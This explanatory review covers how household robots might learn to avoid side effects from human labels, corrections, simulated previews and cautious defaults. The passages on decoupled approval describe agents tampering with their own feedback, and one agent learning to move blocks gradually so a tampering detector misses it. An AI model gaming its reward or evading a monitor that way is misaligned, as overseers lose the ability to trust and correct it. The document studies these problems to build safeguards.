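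A concept also has to apply to objects that were absent during teaching. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) uses a language model to infer the intention behind demonstrations, such as keeping liquids away from electronics. When a new object appears, the model checks whether it plays the same role as one from training. If it does, the robot applies the reward it has already learned, with no further teaching. In four simulated tasks with over 50 new objects, this worked better than matching objects by appearance or by name. However, the matching has no degrees, so a robot that matches a cheap calculator to a laptop would penalise spills on both equally, although an owner might label the first "mild" and the second "severe".

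### The person still needs the concept

Each of these methods needs someone who already knows, at least roughly, what the robot should avoid. Bobu, Paxton and their co-authors assume the teacher knows the true concept. An annotator using FERRET has to recognise when a scene has become acceptable, and FLEX requires someone to notice how the robot's path differs from the one they wanted. ALGAE can name a concept that its user never put into words, but only if the user already respected it in the demonstration.

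A robot can sometimes detect what a person forgot to demonstrate. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations, since people tend to keep a feature steady when they are consistently optimising it. It then describes the uncertain features in words and asks for demonstrations that address them. This recovered the intended reward significantly better than asking random questions. But the robot can measure variation only in features it already has, so it can remind a person about the laptop only if its model includes the laptop.

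An owner who has never thought about the mark a hot pan leaves on a lacquered table has no reason to give a trace or type a correction that would teach the robot about it. A language model could suggest the concept, but the owner would still have to decide whether such marks matter and how much.

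## Whether people can foresee side effects they have never seen

The owner who has never thought about hot pans and lacquer won't volunteer a warning about them. The same owner might still answer correctly if the robot asked what would happen if it put a hot pan on the table. If the pan had already left a white ring, they could easily say how much they minded. These are three separate tasks, and a person may be good at one and poor at another:

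- Judging: the person sees an effect, or reads a description of it, and says how bad it is.
- Predicting: the person learns what the robot would do in some situation and works out what the effect would be.
- Listing: the person names effects that nobody has mentioned.

Labelling severity always involves judging an effect, but an annotator who hasn't seen the effect has to predict it first. People can be inconsistent in judging even effects they can see, but that problem is separate from foresight, which matters only for predicting and listing effects.

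### What each input asks of the annotator

| Input | What the annotator has to go on | Main task |
|---|---|---|
| Severity label after the robot has acted | The effect itself | Judging |
| Severity label or approval for a randomly chosen action | A state, and an action the robot hasn't carried out | Predicting |
| Correction | The robot's behaviour so far | Predicting, if the correction is to prevent the damage |
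| Answer about whether a feature may change | A description of the change | Judging |
| Demonstration | The task alone | Listing |
| Feature trace | A concept the annotator already holds | Listing, unless they have seen the damage |

The random queries in the box-pushing and driving grids can cover actions the robot may never have taken. Saisubramanian and colleagues warn that people may find it hard to approve or disapprove of an action in isolation, because it doesn't convey the robot's overall behaviour. They explain that a user could find out where side effects occur by watching the robot work and seeing the consequences, but that user would be judging effects they had already seen.

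Preventing a side effect through corrections still requires foresight, even though the annotator is watching the robot. To keep the rug clean, they must stop the box before it gets there, and they will do so only if they expect it to leave dirt. If they wait, they can easily judge the dirty rug and correct the robot on its next delivery.

Demonstrations don't prompt people to think about side effects. An owner showing a robot how to carry a box will walk around a rug if they have the rug in mind or walk that way out of habit.

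When Zhang and colleagues' robot asks whether it may move a bookcase, its planner has already predicted the change, so the owner only has to say whether they mind. But the owner might forget that the bookcase keeps a toddler away from a socket, and say yes by mistake. That would remove a protection the owner would have kept if the robot hadn't asked, because the robot doesn't change a feature without permission.

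Feature traces give no prompt either, since the annotator has to bring the concept. Often it will come from damage they have already seen.

### Labelling actions the robot hasn't taken

One reason to ask people about an action in advance is that waiting to see its effect means causing it. Another, given by Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, is that an action can interfere with the feedback about it.

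Suppose a robot can either work or press a button that adds 10 to any rating it receives. Its supervisor rates working 1 and pressing the button 0. If the robot gets feedback on the action it has just taken, working scores 1 and pressing the button scores 10, so it learns to press the button. In decoupled approval, the robot picks two actions independently, carries out one and asks the supervisor to rate the other. If it presses the button half the time, the button adds an average of 5 to the rating of either action. Working then averages 6 and pressing the button averages 5, so the robot learns to work.

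The argument assumes that tampering raises all ratings equally. In one of the simulated tasks, an agent collected apples and could corrupt its feedback by moving blocks. A standard learner tampered in 78% of episodes. An agent that learned from approval of the actions it took tampered in 18%, and its decoupled version tampered in 6%, no more often than an agent whose feedback was secure.

The supervisor has to rate an action whose result they will not see. Uesato and colleagues note that this may make decoupled approval harder to give, since the supervisor has to model state transitions they haven't observed. Their supervisor also has to consider long-term consequences, whereas a severity label usually covers only the immediate effect.

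The experiments didn't test whether people can foresee side effects they have never seen. A neural network trained on the true rewards gave the approval, so the results show how well the method works when the supervisor's foresight is very good.

The simulated annotators in the box-pushing and driving grids had a similar advantage. When the robot asked about a random push, the program answered using the true penalty, so an action nobody had taken was as easy to label as one that had just damaged the rug. Real annotators would probably make more mistakes about random actions than about actions they had watched. The simulations therefore probably overstate the performance of the formats that rely most on prediction, including random approval and exact penalties.

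Asking more questions wouldn't correct a consistent bias. An annotator who doesn't know that the bottom of the box is greasy, for example, will label every push over the rug "none". A scale of none, mild and severe also has no option for "I can't tell", so an annotator who can't predict the effect has to guess, and the robot treats the guess like any other label.

### Noticing what is missing from a list

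Some of the best-known evidence on whether people notice omissions comes from studies of fault trees, diagrams that sort the ways something can fail into branches. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) examined how people assess a tree for a car that fails to start. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the main experiment.

One group of college students saw a tree with six named causes of a car failing to start and a seventh branch for all other problems. Two other groups saw trees with only three of the named causes. One tree left out the starting system, the ignition system and mischief, and the other left out the battery, the fuel system and other engine problems. Participants imagined 100 trips delayed by a car that wouldn't start, and estimated how many of the delays each branch caused. The instructions told everyone that the named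 causes probably didn't cover every possibility.

Students who saw the full tree attributed 7.8% of the delays to "other" and a combined 39% to the starting system, ignition and mischief. Students whose tree lacked those three branches should therefore have put 46.8% under "other", but they put only about twice as much there as the first group. They assigned roughly four fifths of the missing 39% to the causes still listed.

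A second study had the same result. It also found that people who saw a shortened tree gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start. Professional mechanics, with about 15 years of experience on average, were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students.

By analogy, a robot might tell its owner that it knows about walls, vases and doors, then ask whether anything is missing. The owner would probably treat the list as nearly complete, even if the robot warned them that it wasn't. If the second study's result carried over, a short list might also make the robot seem safer than a long one would.

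The analogy is limited because the participants were dividing up percentages, and nobody asked them to name the missing causes. A mechanic who underestimated "other" could surely have named a flat battery. The experiments show that people allow too little for omissions, not that they can't think of what was omitted.

The reason for the error also matters. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations: availability, credibility and ambiguity. If the explanation is availability, the missing causes don't come to mind, and an owner needs help to think of them. If it is credibility, people trust whoever drew up the list, and convincing them that the robot's list is poor might be enough. If it is ambiguity, people are unsure what each branch covers, and they may have counted a missing cause under a remaining branch rather than forgotten it.

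### How experience shapes predictions

Predicting side effects should be easier than listing them because the question names the action. But even experts can be badly wrong about an action they understand well. Slovic and colleagues describe a 1976 study in which seven internationally known geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment could get before its clay foundation failed. Each engineer also gave a range that they thought had a 50% chance of containing the true height, but none of the seven ranges contained it. If the ranges had been as reliable as the engineers believed, and their errors independent, the chance of all seven missing would have been 1 in 128.

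Pushing a box over a rug is much simpler than loading clay, so an annotator might predict the result well. The study is better evidence that people overestimate their accuracy. Slovic and colleagues found the same overconfidence when they asked people to choose the more common of two causes of death and give the odds that they were right. Odds of up to 3 to 1 were reasonably accurate, but when people gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right 73% of the time instead of 99%. A robot could ask annotators how sure they are of a label, but it shouldn't rely on the difference between "fairly sure" and "certain".

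Past experience may also limit the harm people can imagine. Slovic and colleagues quote a 1962 study by Kates, who found that people on flood plains had trouble imagining floods that had never occurred. They seemed to treat the worst recent flood as the upper limit on the losses worth worrying about. Similarly, a robot's owner who has seen nothing worse than a scuffed skirting board might label a hard push against the wall "mild" because they don't think of the water pipe behind it.

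People in studies by Slovic and colleagues tended to overestimate dramatic causes of death and underestimate causes that kill one person at a time. They judged homicide to be about as common as death from stroke, which killed about 11 times as many people. An owner listing what a robot might damage could therefore think of a smashed vase before a floor that slowly loses its varnish, even if the floor would cost more to repair.

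Asking about a side effect may change how severe the owner thinks it is. Slovic and colleagues argue that discussing an unlikely hazard can make it easier to imagine and so seem riskier, regardless of the evidence. If a robot asks about scratching a wall, an owner who had never worried about this might call it "severe", and the robot would take detours to avoid a negligible risk.

All of this evidence is about floods, embankments and causes of death. It gives reasons to expect certain mistakes from annotators, but it can't show how often they would make them.

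### Imagining that the harm has already happened

One way to help people list possible problems is to tell them that something has already gone wrong and ask why. In a "premortem", a project team hears its plan, is told that the plan has failed spectacularly, and writes down every reason it can think of. The equivalent for a household robot would be to tell its owner that the robot delivered every box this week but made them furious, then ask what it did.

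In *The premortem*, Collins calls the research on premortems thin. It began with a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, in which people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who imagined that it might happen. The study didn't assess the quality of those reasons, but Collins points out that Gary Klein, who popularised the premortem in 2007, described the result as a 30% improvement in people's ability to identify reasons correctly.

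If a robot's owner lists 13 possible side effects instead of 10, the extra three might include the one that ruins the table. But they might all be things that would never happen, and the robot would ask a needless question or take a needless detour for each.

A later experiment, by Veinott and colleagues in 2010, measured people's confidence in a plan. In it, 178 students assessed a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. Those who did a premortem, which meant imagining that the plan had failed, lost about twice as much confidence in it as those who listed only its drawbacks or both its advantages and drawbacks. Their confidence also recovered the most after they proposed solutions. This suggests that a premortem can reduce overconfidence, but it doesn't show that a premortem helps people foresee what will go wrong.

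Of these studies, a 2016 experiment by Gallop and Bischoff comes closest to testing foresight. In it, 101 experienced programme managers and engineers worked in teams of four to six on a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had only a contact fuse. Each team had 45 minutes to identify risks, using either a premortem or ordinary brainstorming. A panel of senior academics scored each risk for creativity and plausibility, and counted it as high quality if it scored above 70 on both. Premortem teams found significantly more high-quality risks.

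The scenario came from a real project, so the panel could also check whether teams had found the serious risks that the original planners missed. Premortem teams did better on this too. The evidence is encouraging, but the 101 participants formed only 17 to 25 teams. They were also professionals working in groups, whereas someone teaching a household robot may be alone and have no experience assessing risks.

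A premortem can also introduce a bias. *Problems with Premortems* (2021) reports that premortems reduce overconfidence but lead people to blame imagined failures on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, instead of their own skill or effort. This might do less harm when the imagined failure is a robot's, because the owner has no need to excuse the robot's behaviour. It could still lead owners to overlook side effects that depend on their own actions, such as leaving a laptop where the robot has to carry drinks.

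### What studies of robot users have tested

In their survey, Saisubramanian, Roberts and Zilberstein asked ordinary people about the side effects of a household robot and a self-driving car. Saisubramanian's slides, *Challenges and Directions in Avoiding Negative Side Effects*, describe the design. The researchers gave 500 people an initial questionnaire, then invited 300 of them to complete two surveys, one about the car and one about the robot, a Roomba vacuum cleaner. According to the slides, each survey received 183 valid responses, slightly more than the 180 in the paper on environment shaping.

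The surveys described side effects to participants, such as wet walls and bumpy rides. Participants then chose a low, medium or high level of tolerance and said how the side effects would affect their trust in the system. The middle option for the trust question was that they would lose trust if the system didn't adapt over time.

Saisubramanian reports that, when asked, people were also generally willing to help reduce the side effects and to accept a less efficient robot. They could help by giving feedback, which the slides describe as the simplest option, by marking out areas where the robot could operate safely, or by rearranging the environment. People were more positive about longer routes for the car than for the vacuum, which Saisubramanian attributes to human drivers also going out of their way to avoid a bumpy road.

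These answers show how much people tolerate side effects, not whether they can foresee them, because the researchers described every effect to the participants. Someone thinking about a robot vacuum might never have listed wet walls, but could say how much they would mind them once told about them. The answers about helping show only that people are willing to help. To mark out a safe area, for instance, an owner has to predict where the robot would cause damage, and the survey didn't test whether they could.

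To measure foresight, the researchers could have described the robot and the room without mentioning the side effects, asked participants what might go wrong, and compared their answers with what the robot did. To measure prediction, they could have described one action at a time and asked what effect it would have.

The other studies with people who taught or rated robots have the same gap:

| Study | What participants did | What they already had |
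|---|---|---|
| Coroiu and colleagues, warehouse robots | Rated whether a robot had kept its distance | Experience of the robot moving around them |
| Anand and Saisubramanian, robot arm | Gave feedback on deliveries past obstacles | Side effects that the researchers had chosen and graded |
| Bobu and colleagues, feature traces | Taught three features | A description of each feature |
| FLEX, typed corrections | Said what was wrong with a path | The path the robot should have taken |

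These studies tested whether people can respond to behaviour they have experienced, or pass on a concept the researchers gave them. They didn't test whether people can predict the effects of unfamiliar actions or list effects that nobody has mentioned. Any claim that annotators are good or bad at those tasks therefore relies on analogies with car mechanics, flood plains and project teams.

### Side effects that surprised people

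Oregon State University's *Negative Side Effects* is a public register of side effects that real products have had. Each entry describes the setting, the effect, and where and when it happened. Its creators hoped it would help their field move beyond simple grid worlds.

Several entries in the Oregon State University register concern Roombas. In 2016, and again in 2019, a Roomba in an American home ran over dog faeces, kept cleaning and smeared them around the room. Other owners found that the robot chipped paint from the bottoms of their doors. In South Korea in 2015, a Roomba caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor, and the fire service had to free her. The ranked planner is not meant to handle side effects like that one, which was too dangerous to count as a nuisance and interrupted the cleaning.

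The cases involve different failures of foresight. Dog owners know that dogs sometimes soil the floor and that wheels spread whatever they run over, so many could probably have predicted what a robot vacuum would do if someone had asked them. The difficulty was thinking of the question. With the paint, each knock may do so little damage that an owner watching the robot wouldn't notice anything to label. In the Korean case, designers who expect people to sleep in beds would have had little reason to ask about hair on the floor, while a person who sleeps on the floor might well have asked.

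Other products had side effects that arose from less obvious combinations of circumstances. In January 2017, someone on television asked for a dollhouse, and Amazon's Alexa assistant ordered dollhouses for viewers who owned an Echo speaker. To foresee this, an owner would have had to connect the familiar facts that televisions talk, the assistant listens, and it can spend money. Some cars with automatic lane-keeping swerved left and right on roads with faint markings as the system searched for the centre of the lane. A driver would have had to know how the system worked to expect this.

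Side effects have surprised specialists too. In 2026, AI agents under test affected outside computer systems in ways their testers had not planned for.

A register of incidents like these can't show that people rarely foresee side effects. If an owner thinks of the dog and checks the floor before starting the vacuum, nothing happens and there is no entry. The entries also don't record whether anyone had predicted the problem. A side effect like the smeared floor seems so obvious after the event that it is hard to say how many people would have thought of it.

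The second Roomba incident came three years after the first. The effect was public knowledge by then, but a new owner who hadn't heard about it was no better prepared than the first owner. The person who has to label an effect may never have seen it, even if the manufacturer is familiar with it.

### What owners know that designers don't

One reason to rely on owners is that they have to think about side effects in only one home, while a designer has to foresee them in every home where the robot might work. Saisubramanian and colleagues base environment shaping on the idea that people can use their broader knowledge to help a robot. An owner knows that the dog is old and has accidents, that the table wobbles, and that the cheap-looking bowl belonged to a grandparent. The owner needs no foresight to know these things, and the designer has no way of knowing them.

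Owners also don't need to have seen a robot cause an effect to predict it. Most adults have dragged furniture over a floor or walked on a carpet in dirty shoes, so they can work out what a muddy box will do to a rug. Most of the side effects in the simulations, such as dirty rugs, broken vases and splashed pedestrians, are familiar kinds of harm. This is a good reason to think people could correctly label many actions the robot hasn't taken, though the simulations didn't test it.

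Experience helps people predict what an action does more than which action a robot will take. Someone vacuuming by hand would stop when they hit dog mess, so an owner who pictured themselves doing the job would not expect the robot to carry on around the room. A label query avoids part of this problem by describing the action, but it describes only one. An owner who reads "The robot drives over the mess" would picture a small patch to clean up, unless they also know that the robot will keep going.

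It also helps if people can picture the action. Uesato and colleagues suggest that supervising low-level motor commands would be less natural than supervising actions that specify where the robot should go. An owner can predict what might happen if an arm carries a full cup over a laptop, but would have little idea what happens if the arm's fourth joint turns by two degrees, even though both could describe the same moment.

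Someone familiar with a type of harm may still not recognise a new way of causing it. Another experiment by Uesato and colleagues illustrates this, although the observer was a neural network and not a person. They trained the network to detect tampering from labelled examples, and in a test it detected every case by an agent it hadn't seen before. They then trained a new agent that lost reward when the network detected tampering. The earlier agents had moved one block into place. The new agent learned to alternate between two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without the network ending the episode.

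A planner that minimises learned penalties tends to favour side effects the annotator failed to foresee, even though it isn't trying to deceive anyone. Suppose an annotator labels pushing a box on the rug "severe" and on the doormat "mild", but labels pushing it on the lacquered floor "none" because they don't foresee that it will scratch the lacquer. If a route within the robot's slack crosses only lacquer, the robot will take it on every delivery, because the two correct labels penalise the other surfaces. Once scratches appear, the owner can label them without having to foresee anything, but by then the floor is already damaged.

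## Showing annotators effects before they happen

The owner of a lacquered floor can call scratches severe as soon as they see them. If the robot could show the owner those scratches before its first delivery, the owner could judge them before the floor was damaged. Several methods attempt this by letting the robot make its mistakes in a simulator or a learned model of the world.

### Exploring without an annotator

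The simplest version does not need a person to watch the robot. When Saisubramanian and colleagues let their robot explore a simulator that returned the penalties, the robot performed about equally well whether it took random actions 10%, 50% or 90% of the time.

The simulator could return only the penalties someone had programmed into it. If a designer never thought about lacquer, the robot can scratch the simulated floor repeatedly without learning to avoid it. Exploration therefore moves the job of listing side effects from the owner to the designer, who knows less about the home. The alternative is to have a person watch the simulated behaviour and judge it.

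### Labelling behaviour that never happened

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, take this approach with a method called ReQueST, short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization":

1. The robot collects examples of how the world responds to actions, and trains a model to predict the next state.
2. It uses the model to invent trajectories that would be informative to ask about.
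3. A person labels each step "good", "neutral" or "unsafe".
4. The robot trains several neural networks on the labels and averages their predictions. Each category has a fixed reward, such as 1, 0 and −10.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the person is satisfied with what it has learned. Only then does it start work, planning with the learned model and reward.

The robot invents four kinds of trajectory, including some that maximise disagreement between the networks, so the person's labels are likely to change the networks' predictions. Others differ as much as possible from anything the person has already labelled. Trajectories with the lowest predicted reward provide more examples of harm and let the person check whether the robot has correctly learned what is unsafe.

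The fourth kind has the highest predicted reward. If an owner had labelled the rug and the doormat but overlooked the lacquer, ReQueST would show the owner the route across the lacquer before the robot took it.

An invented trajectory also has to make sense to the person. The robot chooses the trajectory τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where J measures how informative the trajectory is, p is its probability under the learned model, and λ sets the importance of realism. Suppose one trajectory has J = 5 but a log-probability of −20, because the box slides through a table leg. A realistic one has J = 3 and a log-probability of −4. With λ = 0.1, they score 3 and 2.6, so the robot shows the impossible one. With λ = 0.2, they score 1 and 2.2, and it shows the realistic one.

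### Results with simulated annotators

Reddy and colleagues used simulated annotators to test ReQueST on a navigation task, a car-racing game and handwritten digit recognition. In the navigation task, the agent had to reach a goal without entering a trap. It started far from the trap during training but close to it in the test. ReQueST learned to classify every unsafe state correctly, and its agent never entered the trap. Agents that could get labels only for places they had visited did not learn about any unsafe states and failed 75% of the time.

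The researchers designed this task to favour questions about unvisited places, and describe the set-up as a sanity check. They wrote the movement model by hand and let the agent ask about any point on the map. The result shows why such questions are useful, but not that a robot can learn a good enough model to ask them. When the agent started in the same place in training and testing, ReQueST did no better than the simpler methods.

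Car racing was a harder test because the model had to learn from images. The invented trajectories were incomprehensible even with a high λ, so the researchers started each one from a real state and made it follow the model's predictions. ReQueST then outperformed the simpler methods. Removing the low-reward trajectories reduced its performance most, because they showed the car leaving the road, which was rare in the other data.

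Collecting the data for the model can cause harm. The agents in these experiments learned by acting at random, and a household robot that did so might dirty the rug. Reddy and colleagues suggest reusing the model for many later tasks, so that data need not be collected again for each one, or training it on safe demonstrations and records of past failures.

### A test with human labels

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) replaced the simulated annotators with paid contractors. The agent had to eat three apples in a simulated 3D arena, one of them behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version, the arena had no walls and the agent could fall off the edge.

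Twenty contractors spent eight hours each exploring the arena and were told to avoid danger. The agent learned its model from their 160 hours of data. Labelling took only another ten hours. The contractors watched invented clips and, for each one, drew a curve between −1 and 1 to show how good or bad every moment was. A clip covered less than a second of movement and took about 90 seconds to label. Performance levelled off after about 250 clips.

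In the arena without walls, training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than standard reinforcement learning, and contractors caused all of the ReQueST falls while exploring. The standard agent fell more than 900 times even in the best case, but it performed better on the task, learning to eat all three apples while the ReQueST agent averaged two.

In another version, the distance between two red blocks determined the reward the agent received, so touching them was unsafe. Only ReQueST learned the task. The standard agent pushed the blocks apart, which kept its reward permanently high, and barely ate any apples.

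The researchers also tried the labels "good", "neutral" and "unsafe". With these, the agent barely managed to eat one apple, mainly because only about ten of the first 500 clips showed an apple disappearing. This scarcity may matter less for a household robot that already has a reward for its task and needs labels only for side effects.

This is good evidence that people can judge invented behaviour well enough to make an agent safer. It is weaker evidence about unseen effects, because Rahtz and colleagues told the contractors to give low values near the edge and the blocks, so nobody had to discover from a clip that something was harmful.

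In a further experiment, the researchers retrained the model without any trajectory that included an unsafe state, then collected new labels. The agent was about as safe as before. The retrained model had no examples of falling, so its clips could show the agent nearing the edge but presumably not what would happen next. The contractors had to predict the fall from what they already knew. This works for a cliff, but an owner who sees a box cross a lacquered floor without knowing that its base is rough will see nothing wrong.

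Even a knowledgeable person may see no warning in a clip. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where the situation changes from safe to unsafe almost instantly. They suggest training the model on plastic cups, hoping that what it learns will carry over.

### A model shows only the effects it contains

Every method that shows people simulated effects is limited by the accuracy of its model. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* points out that a plan may have real side effects that an inaccurate model fails to predict. The model may have no way to represent a scratch, or it may represent scratches but wrongly predict that pushing a box never causes them.

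In the second case, seeing the prediction could be worse than seeing none. The paper describes people who rely on a model that shows that a side effect is impossible, and so don't rule it out in the goal they set. An owner who was wondering about the lacquer might stop worrying after seeing an unmarked floor in the simulation.

Models learned from images can also miss small effects. Rahtz and colleagues used frames of 96 by 72 pixels and trained their model to minimise the average squared error over the pixels. A scratch five pixels long would fill about 0.07% of such a frame. Leaving it out would hardly affect the error, so training would do little to teach the model to include it.

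A sufficiently detailed model could instead reveal effects its user had overlooked. In the planning paper's example, a truck has to reach a factory but leaks oil, which blocks the paths of a beaver and a raccoon. The goal mentions only the factory, but the planner can detect the problem because the model records which places are contaminated and how that affects the animals. However, researchers wrote those details into the model by hand. The paper argues that models learned from data will need to include more effects than the task requires.

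People who see the robot's plans as well as its predictions can sometimes supply knowledge the model lacks. The paper describes an earlier method that generates several different plans and lets the user pick one. An owner who knows the lacquer is soft could reject the route across it, even if the model predicted no damage. But choosing between plans may take more effort than people are willing to give, and it helps only if they have the missing knowledge.

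### Learning where the model fails

An incomplete model is less dangerous if the robot can tell when not to rely on it. *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car trained in a simulator without emergency vehicles. The car has no feature that distinguishes an ambulance from a large white car, so it keeps driving when it should pull over.

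A blind spot is an observation for which the robot's chosen action is unacceptable in at least one of the real situations that look the same to it. When the robot is missing a feature, these situations can receive contradictory labels, which help reveal the blind spot. For example, a robot without a feature for rugs might average its labels and give every push the same moderate penalty. If it looked for blind spots instead, it would treat a single "unacceptable" label as a sign that pushing can go wrong, and would ask for help before pushing.

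"Acceptable" labels are much weaker evidence. If one in ten pushes that look alike to the robot crosses a rug, the robot still has a 12% chance of getting 20 "acceptable" labels in a row. Demonstrations add another source of error because a person may act differently from the robot when both actions are fine. The method therefore uses an algorithm to estimate how common blind spots are and how often the labels mislead.

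The robot then trains a random forest to predict blind spots in situations without labels. Blind spots are rare, so the robot repeats those examples during training, then adjusts the forest's threshold so that it doesn't predict too many. The forest can help only if blind spots correlate with features the robot records. For example, ambulances tend to be large and white, and a rug might usually lie near a sofa. If the robot records only whether it is pushing, it will have to ask before every push.

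Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the method in two games with a simulated annotator. In one, based on Flappy Bird, the agent had to fly low near copper pipes but couldn't tell copper from steel. It asked for help whenever it predicted a blind spot. The table shows the results with a lenient annotator, who objected only to the more serious mistakes.

| When the agent asked for help | Reward | Share of steps with a question |
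|---|---|---|
| Never | −316 | 0% |
| At blind spots learned from corrections | −125 | 14% |
| At blind spots learned from demonstrations | −186 | 23% |
| At blind spots learned from demonstrations, with a review of the differences | −373 | 5% |
| Always | 13 | 100% |

Corrections closed a little over half the gap between never asking and always asking. At the same rate, a robot would ask five or six questions during a 40-step delivery, which an owner might tolerate at first but probably not for a year.

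With the review, the annotator said whether each of the agent's differing actions would really have been unacceptable. This made the labels more accurate, but the agent did worse than one that never asked for help. It didn't ask at the early steps, because the annotator had judged them safe, and it ended up flying too high. The less accurate labels had made it ask at those steps, so more accurate labels don't guarantee better behaviour if they cover only individual steps.

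Corrections also leave the worst states unlabelled, because the annotator steers the agent away before it reaches them. The researchers had the agent estimate where its actions would have led, then apply the "unacceptable" label to those later states. In the other game, where the agent catches falling fruit, this worked about as well as letting it run into danger. As in ReQueST, the agent used a learned model to find out about harm without causing it.

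But someone still has to recognise the harm. In the earlier paper *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2019) accept that people have blind spots too, and study when a person and an agent should hand control to each other. Their method uses demonstrations to identify features that the person uses but the agent lacks, so it can't identify a feature that neither of them uses.

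### Lists of harms from a language model

*An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* suggests building general knowledge bases of human preferences and social norms, which a planner could use to fill in what a goal leaves out. A language model could do something similar for a household robot. Given a description of the robot and the room, it would list what might go wrong, and the owner would judge each item instead of having to come up with the list. This wouldn't require a simulator that can render scratches.

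The value of showing owners a model's list of possible side effects depends on how many effects it includes that the owners would have missed and the robot would cause. Results from systems such as ALGAE and FLEX don't measure this, because these systems name a feature only after a person has given a demonstration or a correction. To test it properly, researchers would ask owners for their own list, show them the model's, and then check both against what the robot did. As in a premortem, a longer list isn't necessarily better, so counting the extra items wouldn't be enough.

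Long lists also take time to judge. At five seconds an item, an owner would need about 17 minutes to go through 200 possible harms, and might find only three that matter. The robot could shorten the list by leaving out anything its planned routes wouldn't change. But it couldn't check for scratches if its model had no feature for them, and harms missing from the model are the ones most worth showing.

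As with the fault trees, an owner might assume that a long, fluent list is complete. Asking the owner to write a list first could reduce this risk, and would add facts about the home that the language model has no access to.

### Defaults for effects nobody has labelled

Some effects will remain unlabelled whichever method the robot uses, so it needs a rule for them. Treating them as harmless doesn't block any useful actions, but it leaves the lacquer unprotected. More cautious rules protect the lacquer but also stop the robot from doing things nobody would mind.

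One option is for the robot to be cautious about anything unfamiliar. Inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, treats the reward a designer wrote as evidence of what they wanted, not as a complete statement of it. A reward written for bare floors gives almost no evidence about how the designer feels about lacquer. The robot can then plan for the worst penalty that the evidence allows.

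Suppose the direct route takes ten steps, four of them on lacquer, and a detour takes 14. If each step counts as 1 and the added penalty for lacquer could be anything from 0 to 10 a step, the worst-case totals are 50 for the direct route and 14 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour. It takes those four extra steps even if the lacquer is scratch-proof. In a home where every room has an unfamiliar floor, it might do hardly any work. Saisubramanian and colleagues add that the method doesn't scale to large, complex settings, and that changing a deployed robot's reward requires extensive testing.

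Another option is to penalise changes that the robot can't undo. Relative reachability, the measure from the 2018 paper with the eggs and the vase, compares the states the robot can still reach with those it could have reached had it done nothing. Suppose a room has a vase that is intact or broken and a chair that can stand in four places, so there are eight possible states. The robot can still reach all eight after moving the chair, but only four after breaking the vase. In a simple version of the measure, the penalty for breaking the vase is therefore one half.

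The robot can therefore move furniture freely, but a penalty weighted heavily enough to protect the vase may also stop it cracking eggs for breakfast. The measure also does not count damage the robot could repair but never does, such as a drawer it leaves open for the dog.

Attainable utility generalises this idea. It measures how much an action changes the robot's ability to achieve a set of other goals, so the designer doesn't have to list specific harms. But if gains in ability count as well as losses, the robot could be penalised for charging its battery or clearing a blocked corridor. The measure also depends on which goals are chosen, and it may miss a scratched floor if the scratch doesn't affect the robot's ability to achieve any of them.

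The planning paper mentions a cruder default, which is to change as few facts about the world as possible. This would discourage unnecessary damage, but it treats every fact as equally important. If one route means breaking a vase and another means moving three chairs, the robot will break the vase because that changes only one fact.

A default can also be based on how people have arranged the room. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a method by Shah and others that assumes a room already reflects its occupants' preferences. An intact vase in a busy hallway, for example, suggests people have been walking round it. The method could reduce needless caution, but it might also make the robot preserve a pile of laundry that nobody has put away yet.

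The owner's answers can recover some of the useful action that a cautious default gives up. If avoiding lacquer adds four steps to each of ten daily deliveries, one label of "none" saves 40 steps a day, while a label of "severe" adds no steps because the robot was already taking the detour. The robot should therefore ask first about the unlabelled features that take the most steps to avoid. It should also show the owner what the box might do to the floor, because an owner who answers "none" without foreseeing the scratches removes the floor's only protection.
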